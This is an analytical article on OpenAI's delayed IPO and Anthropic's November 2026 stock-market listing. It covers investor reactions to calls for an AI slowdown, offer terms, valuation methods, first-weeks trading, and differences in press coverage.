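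Investors may also have learned something new from the delay, even though they already knew the date. In June the reported reason was that investors might not pay $1 trillion, a problem that strong growth could solve. In September Altman said that safety work came first, which suggested that OpenAI might release its models more slowly. An investor could reasonably respond by lowering their estimate of OpenAI's future revenue without changing their view of when it would list.

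### Whether investors believed in a slowdown

Luria saw no real cut in the companies' listing plans, computing or training, as he had told CNBC. He also told Roytburg that a slowdown was all or nothing, because either every developer raced ahead or every developer agreed to stop. The companies had not announced a moratorium on training, and he said that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down".

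Luria's argument fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Altman had just ruled out a 2026 IPO, and OpenAI had paused some training in August, so it had partly done two of the things on Luria's list. But he was right about computing capacity, since neither company offered to cut its commitments.

Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, also wanted evidence beyond statements. He told Reuters that he would worry if he saw cancelled orders and cancelled data-centre contracts. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, doubted there would be a large slowdown, because leading AI companies had only recently begun big new infrastructure investments. But he called the debate a considerable new risk for chip shares, because investors were already counting on a very favourable outcome. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management made a similar point to Reuters, saying that prices left "virtually zero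 margin of error".

These views are compatible, because an investor can think a slowdown unlikely and still sell. If chip shares would lose 40% in a real slowdown, and the probability of one rose from 5% to 15% over the weekend, the shares should fall by about 4%, which is close to what happened to Nvidia and AMD. Investors may only have begun to take the possibility somewhat seriously after ignoring it, so the sell-off is not evidence that they expected the companies to stop.

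Two other investors looked beyond the immediate fall. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth thought a credible safety framework would make long-term spending on data centres "easier to underwrite", and was more afraid that regulators would overreact. Trump made an overreaction less likely the same day by calling the threat from AI "a hoax". Dan Ives, a technology analyst, wrote on X that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down. His argument supports Amodei's claim that a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead, which gives anyone buying Anthropic's shares a reason to hope it would not do so.

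Strategists whom Bloomberg surveyed over the weekend saw the calls as a possible drag, according to Randall. Large private investors seem to have been less worried. In the days after the essay, newspapers reported talks that valued OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion and Anthropic at about $2 trillion, 41% and 107% above their spring valuations. Both sets of talks had probably begun before that weekend, so they don't cleanly measure the reaction to it. But they suggest that the investors closest to the two companies expected rapid growth rather than a long pause.

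### Going first or second

Because OpenAI was waiting until 2027 to list, Anthropic could expect to be the only large company on a US exchange whose main business was building frontier models. SpaceX also owned an AI developer, but buying its shares meant investing in its rocket business too. Investors who wanted a stake in frontier AI would have had few other choices, and such scarcity usually raises a share's price.

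Anthropic could also seek money from investors before OpenAI did. It was considering raising up to $100 billion, more than twice what all US IPOs had raised in 2025. Funds that limit how much they invest in one industry might have little room left for OpenAI a few months later. OpenAI's executives evidently saw this advantage too, as they had reportedly worried in January about listing second.

The September sell-off gave both companies another reason to list quickly. If investors feared that regulation or another accident could slow the industry, a company that could sell shares in the autumn had good reason not to wait for spring, but only Anthropic was in a position to sell shares that soon.

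The main argument for going second is that OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's listing. In June OpenAI's advisers had to guess what investors would pay for an AI company from two weeks of trading in SpaceX. Anthropic's shares would give them a much closer comparison. They could see how investors valued its revenue, how investors reacted to warnings about catastrophe in a prospectus, and whether investors minded having so few votes. From mid-December, once the SEC published its questions about Anthropic's drafts, OpenAI's lawyers could also read them and correct their own draft before the SEC asked the same things.

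A company that lists second learns what investors want, but they will value it using its rival's share price, which it cannot control.

OpenAI had more to learn from watching its rival list first, but less time to use what it learned. If Anthropic's shares did badly, OpenAI could wait for a better market only as long as its cash lasted, and its losses were much larger than Anthropic's. If they did well, OpenAI could list quickly, although investors would already have seen a prospectus from a faster-growing company. On balance, Anthropic's position looks better, because it had stronger accounts and did not need a rival to show investors what they were worth.

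Berkowitz and Phifer also saw a contest over reputation. They wrote that after Altman's move it was up to Amodei to respond, especially given Amodei's warning that day. If Amodei went ahead with the IPO, he would look less worried than Altman, although he had written the more alarming text. To gain this advantage, Altman gave up only a small chance of listing that year.

### How the press told the story

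Most outlets had the same few facts but led with different ones. In Axios, Berkowitz and Phifer attributed the delay to the safety work OpenAI had to do and connected it to the growing fear of AI catastrophe. They wrote that the market had expected very large IPOs from both companies that year. This was out of date for OpenAI, and they did not mention the June reports that Altman was holding out for $1 trillion. A reader who relied on their article would have thought OpenAI had given up an imminent listing for safety.

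*Fortune*, which had the interview, also led with safety. In her newsletter, Garfinkle expressed some doubt about the safety talk, but she too omitted the June reports, which would have supported her doubt. In a different *Fortune* article, her colleague Ma mentioned the role of SpaceX's share price, which is evidence against the magazine's own headline that markets "aren't the culprit".

Randall wrote in InvestmentNews, a publication for financial advisers, that both companies were asking the industry to slow down while their listing plans diverged, which he called "a contradiction that rattled AI-related stocks". He also contrasted Anthropic's $517 billion of compute commitments with Amodei's essay, which the Axios article did not do. But the different listing plans were no reason to sell Nvidia, and investors would have worried about chip demand even if both companies had been about to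 list. The contradiction is also smaller than he suggested, because Amodei had asked for a collective slowdown.

Stan wrote in The Next Web that the date was not new and that anyone reporting the delay as that week's decision "has the sequence wrong". The next day, a German market bulletin, *OpenAI sagt IPO überraschend ab, Softbank taumelt in Tokio* (2026), did almost exactly that, reporting that OpenAI had unexpectedly cancelled its IPO and that Altman had pulled the emergency brake. Stan's account was much more accurate, although Altman had now ruled out any remaining chance of a 2026 listing.

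How outlets framed the contrast affected how they explained the fall in share prices. The German bulletin put the cancelled IPO and SoftBank's fall together in its headline. Two days after Stan's article, her colleague Stanciuc attributed the same fall to the calls for a slowdown, an explanation that fits the evidence better. Xinhua treated the share prices and the listings separately. It blamed the slowdown calls for the fall in technology shares and added that the safety debate had "clouded the public listing calendar".

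Few of these articles asked why Anthropic was going ahead. They treated its IPO as normal and OpenAI's delay as the decision that needed explaining, partly because Altman had given a reason and Amodei, in the quiet period, had not. As a result, journalists judged Altman's motives by five months of reports about OpenAI's finances, but Amodei's mostly by his own essay.

By October commentators were asking how a listing would affect Anthropic. Kahn's worry about the company's governance was similar to Altman's argument for keeping OpenAI private. Once Anthropic published its S-1, commentators could also check the financial explanations for the two companies' different plans. Anthropic's large reserves made it hard to argue that the plans differed because it was desperate for money.

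### What the November listing could test

If Luria was right that the slowdown was only talk, investors should still have been willing to value Anthropic at about $2 trillion, roughly the figure they were discussing before the essay, unless the whole market had fallen. Anthropic's compute commitments should also have kept growing between September and the sale. A lower price alone would not prove him wrong, because investors could have marked the shares down over slower growth or higher costs.

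If Arcuri and Humphries were right that safety had become a risk investors had to price, Anthropic should have had to sell its shares at a discount. The roadshow is the best test of this, because investors had read the warnings in the S-1 by then and could still refuse to buy. A cut in the price range after a new incident or call for regulation would support their view. An increase would suggest that investors had read about "catastrophic or existential risks" and still thought the price was fair.

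If Kratz is right that credible safety rules help investors, Anthropic's shares should rise on news of moderate regulation that binds all developers and fall on news of a ban. Carlson's prediction that shareholders would demand growth will take longer to test. A first day of trading can show how much growth investors expect, but not how they will react when a company delays a model and misses a forecast.

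The arguments for going first and for going second lead to opposite predictions about how a strong Anthropic debut would affect OpenAI. If Anthropic's main advantage was reaching investors' money first, a strong debut should have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. If OpenAI's advantage was letting a rival test demand, a strong debut should have made OpenAI's shares easier to sell, and a weak one should have hurt both companies.

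SoftBank, which holds about 13% of OpenAI, is an obvious place to look for the answer. Its shares fell by as much as 16.58% the day after Anthropic's debut, but EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026) reports that Asian technology stocks were falling broadly at the time, so, as in June and September, one would first have to subtract the wider market's movement. The terms private investors offered OpenAI before and after 19 November are a more direct test, because those investors were deciding whether to buy shares in OpenAI itself.

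## What Anthropic's November listing showed

When Anthropic disclosed its confidential filing in June, the press expected its shares to start trading in October. *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line* (Mawson, 2026) reported that the company was expected to raise more than $60 billion at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic listed on 19 November, a month later than expected, but raised much more money, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

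### Why November

Anthropic does not appear to have explained the delay. The SEC's review may account for much of it. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. At the pace it kept from then on, it would have had to file by 7 October to be trading by the end of that month.

Slower growth may also have played a part. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that finance chief Krishna Rao and other executives briefed major investors in San Francisco in October, partly to calm concerns about slower revenue growth in the third quarter. Those investors would have wanted to see the quarter's accounts before buying. SEC rules also required the accounts in any prospectus for a sale after about 11 November, when the June figures would be too old. Anthropic added the third-quarter accounts on 2 November, so if it had hoped to sell shares before the slowdown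 became visible, it was a few weeks too late.

### The terms and the money

| | Launch, 10 November | Pricing, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Shares offered | 825 million | 980 million |
| Value of the sale | $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares the underwriters could buy | 123.75 million | 147 million |

Anthropic and its banks raised the price and the number of shares during the roadshow. Together, the changes made the sale a third larger than it would have been at the middle of the original price range.

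Reported proceeds range from $79 billion to $118 billion because the reports count different things. The 980 million shares sold at $83 each brought in $81.3 billion, but about $2 billion of that went to existing holders who sold some of their stock, leaving Anthropic with a little over $79 billion. *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment in biggest IPO ever* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven business partners also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price. Adding that to the $81.3 billion gives the widely quoted total of $107.3 billion. The highest figure, almost $118 billion, leaves out the existing holders' $2 billion and assumes that the underwriters buy all the extra shares covered by their option.

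In September, Anthropic had been considering selling up to $100 billion of stock at a valuation of about $2 trillion. With the partners' help, it raised the money it wanted, but at a lower valuation. Excluding the underwriters' extra shares, it sold about $105 billion of new stock, or about 7% of the company, counting all existing and potential shares. At September's valuation, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 5%.

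The partners' $26 billion is also weaker evidence of investor confidence than the rest. The buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all sell Anthropic computing capacity or chips. A supplier can have reasons to finance a large customer even if it thinks the shares are expensive.

### Why reports gave two valuations

Newspapers valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it set its share price. After the first day of trading, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower figure of $1.3 trillion, although the share price had risen. The two figures are based on different numbers of shares.

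The $1.3 trillion counts only existing shares, roughly 13 billion at the closing price of $97. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, so it also counts the shares that would be created if staff exercised their options and other holders converted their securities. At $83 a share, it covers about 18 billion shares, five billion or so more than exist now.

| Share price | Value of about 13 billion existing shares | Fully diluted value, about 18 billion shares |
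|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $97, the first day's close | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $111.50, the first trade | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $121.04, the close on 3 December | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

These share counts are estimates from rounded figures, and data providers may leave out some classes of stock. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares, but the market value it gave implies about 13.2 billion. The smaller number probably covers a single class.

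Valuations in private funding talks are normally fully diluted, so the $2 trillion from September is comparable to the figures in the right-hand column. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, compared it with the $1.3 trillion instead and found the result "far below" expectations. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation about 25% below the September figure and ended its first day about 12% below it. Two weeks later, the company was worth more than $2 trillion.

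### The first day

Trading began just before noon in New York at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. The shares touched $115.10 and fell within minutes. By 12:17 they were at $96, and investors had traded 312 million of them, almost a third of the number sold in the IPO. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put the close at just over $97.

By the evening, investors who had received shares at $83 were 17% ahead, while those who had bought at the open had lost about 13%. Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so some of them got the $83 price, but many others could buy only on the exchange.

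At the closing price, the same 980 million shares would have raised almost $14 billion more. Underwriters usually set the price low enough to leave new investors some gain, partly so that those investors will buy the next large offering too. The discount from Anthropic's banks looked smaller a few days later, when the price fell below $83.

The main US indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, on worries about AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the Nasdaq Composite had risen more than 1% after the opening bell. Anthropic's 17% gain is more impressive given the weak market, though investors may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's.

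### The share price since

| Date | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 | +17% |
| 20 November, during trading | About $86 | +4% |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 1 December, during trading | Above $110 | At least +33% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

Anthropic's shares had lost most of their first-day gain by the second day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). They fell again on Monday 23 November, while shares in companies that build and supply data centres rose sharply. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to Anthropic's governance and to the shares that could later come onto the market. The next day, Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 for the first time (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share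 Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

Nobody established the cause of that fall. The technology analyst Dan Ives thought investors were putting money into other companies, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). That fits what had happened on Monday. Another analyst, quoted in Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called it "the real price discovery", meaning investors were only now finding out what the shares were worth. The research teams at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive.

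Axios reported the same day that staff at both companies doubted their strongest models were safe to release, but the report probably did not cause the sell-off. Anthropic's shares had been falling since the middle of their first day, and the accounts of the sell-off do not mention the report. If it did lead some investors to sell, the effect must have been brief, because the shares rose in each of the next six sessions.

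By 3 December Anthropic's shares had risen almost 50% from their lowest close, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) gives two reasons for the recovery. One was that the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its large-company index. Funds that copy an index must buy the shares in it at any price, so this part of the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought Anthropic was worth. The other was news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

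After the market closed on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, under a rule that lets a new company join after 15 trading days. Only investors who had anticipated the announcement could have bought shares because of it before then. More index funds will now have to buy the shares, but SpaceX fell by almost 7% on the day it joined the same index in July, as The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) notes.

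### The doubters

In *Newsweek*'s *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the valuation "too rich for our tastes". He cited the many unknowns, including the size of the market and whether Anthropic could keep competitors out of it. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or right after it, because a better chance often comes later.

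Fisher's advice worked well for anyone who followed it promptly. A buyer who waited until 24 November could have paid $76 instead of $111.50, but by 3 December the price was higher than at any point on the first day. Hobbs's objection is harder to test, because nobody can tell from two weeks of trading how large Anthropic's market will become or how much of it competitors will take.

The research firm New Constructs went much further in October, saying Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. Anthropic held about $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so on that estimate the business itself was worth very little. This is extreme for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue, but it has some basis because Anthropic had also promised to spend about $900 billion on computing. If growth stopped, those contracts could cost more than the business earned.

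Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The share price swings of the first two weeks support her warning about volatility. They also affect savers who never chose to own Anthropic, because funds that track an index containing the company have to hold its shares.

### The trouble at Nvidia

Nvidia was about to invest in Anthropic when the roadshow began. Tangermann wrote that enthusiasm for AI had fallen just as politicians who had campaigned against data centres were preparing to take control of Congress.

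Analysts and investors told *Fortune* that they did not expect the scandal to stop the IPO or damage Anthropic's main business. They were more concerned about the scrutiny that would follow. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expected "much tougher questions" once Anthropic began to report quarterly results, and Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University expected a closer look at its ties to Nvidia. One investor thought Huang's departure might even help, because he and Amodei had clashed over regulation and chip exports to China.

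The scandal may have lowered the price Anthropic could get, but the company still priced its shares above its range six days later. Anthropic's shares fell on 23 November, when Huang's return set off the surge in data-centre shares, so they did not simply follow Nvidia's fortunes after the listing.

### Investors and the warning of catastrophe

Anthropic raised a record sum, although it had warned buyers of a possible catastrophe and its chief executive had spent the autumn asking the industry to slow down. Investors bought more shares than the company first offered, at a higher price than it first asked. Such warnings evidently don't prevent a frontier developer from raising money on that scale.

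This counts against the view Timothy Arcuri and James Humphries held in September, that a slowdown had become a real risk for AI shares. If investors had strongly feared a slowdown in November, Anthropic would probably have had to cut its price range. The evidence is not conclusive, because the range may already have included a discount. At $70 to $78 a share, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion fully diluted, roughly a third less than it had discussed in September. Slower growth and a falling market could explain that gap, but so could some concern about safety, and the final price is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

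Gil Luria's prediction was more accurate. He had dismissed the slowdown as talk, and Anthropic's compute commitments kept growing until the roadshow. The offer price valued the company below the $2 trillion his view implied, but the whole market had also fallen, and by early December Anthropic's market value had passed $2 trillion.

Buyers may have ignored the warning, thought it exaggerated, or believed it and concluded that a careful developer was a better investment. But if Pejic is right about the encryption news, the shares rose partly because Anthropic's models had become better at defeating security. OpenAI had slowed its work in August over a similar ability. Researchers can use such results to repair weak standards before an attacker finds them, so shareholders were not necessarily rewarding recklessness. Still, a model can become more dangerous and more commercially valuable at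 the same time, and a share price mainly reflects the commercial value.

The share price cannot show whether the listing has harmed Anthropic's safety work. By early December the company had not yet published results as a listed company, so its managers had never had to tell public shareholders that they had missed a forecast because a model was unsafe to release. The first earnings report will give some indication of how Anthropic explains a costly delay, if it has had one.

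### What it meant for OpenAI

In the week of the debut, Altman told the news site Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI was then struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors. The strong demand for Anthropic's shares did not automatically extend to OpenAI's.

Pejic argues that the listing made it harder for OpenAI to go public and left it in a "down-round trap", able to sell shares only at a lower valuation than before. He sees no reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic without a very heavy discount. In the third quarter OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue, against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. He adds that Anthropic takes 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models, close to double OpenAI's share. He expects an IPO to value OpenAI well below the $1.25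 trillion it was seeking privately.

Part of Pejic's argument was already out of date when *Fortune* published it on 4 December. He reasoned that a wild and lasting rally in Anthropic's shares would have suggested that the market could bear a second, more speculative AI listing, and that no such rally had occurred. The shares had closed the day before at 46% above the offer price. Six good sessions are hardly a lasting rally, but they considerably weaken his argument.

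If investors valued both companies at the same multiple of third-quarter revenue, OpenAI would be worth about 59% as much as Anthropic, because it had about 59% of Anthropic's revenue. At Anthropic's offer price, OpenAI would be worth roughly $880 billion, little more than its valuation in March. At Anthropic's price on 3 December, it would be worth about $1.3 trillion, slightly more than the valuation it was seeking. This estimate rose by about $400 billion in two weeks because Anthropic's share price rose, not because OpenAI's business changed.

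Investors would probably pay less than this for OpenAI because of its losses, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It also doesn't show what they would have paid if OpenAI had listed in November instead of Anthropic. OpenAI would have published worse financial results and had no listed rival for comparison. Investors might have valued it more highly for being the first company of its kind to list, or refused to buy its shares.

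OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was below target and, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), roughly the same as two months earlier. Customers had responded coolly to its latest model, GPT-6.2. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.37%. AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%, and Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, reached its lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia fell by a similar amount to AMD and Broadcom, but it had problems of its own that day.

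Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at Forex.com, connected the selling to OpenAI's missed target and its plans for a 2027 listing, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Although OpenAI was still private, a leaked revenue figure could move its suppliers' shares. Flat revenue is a more serious problem for OpenAI's IPO than anything in Anthropic's debut. Friar had said in August that strong growth might bring the listing forward, and investors who can buy shares in a faster-growing rival will want to see that growth before they value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.
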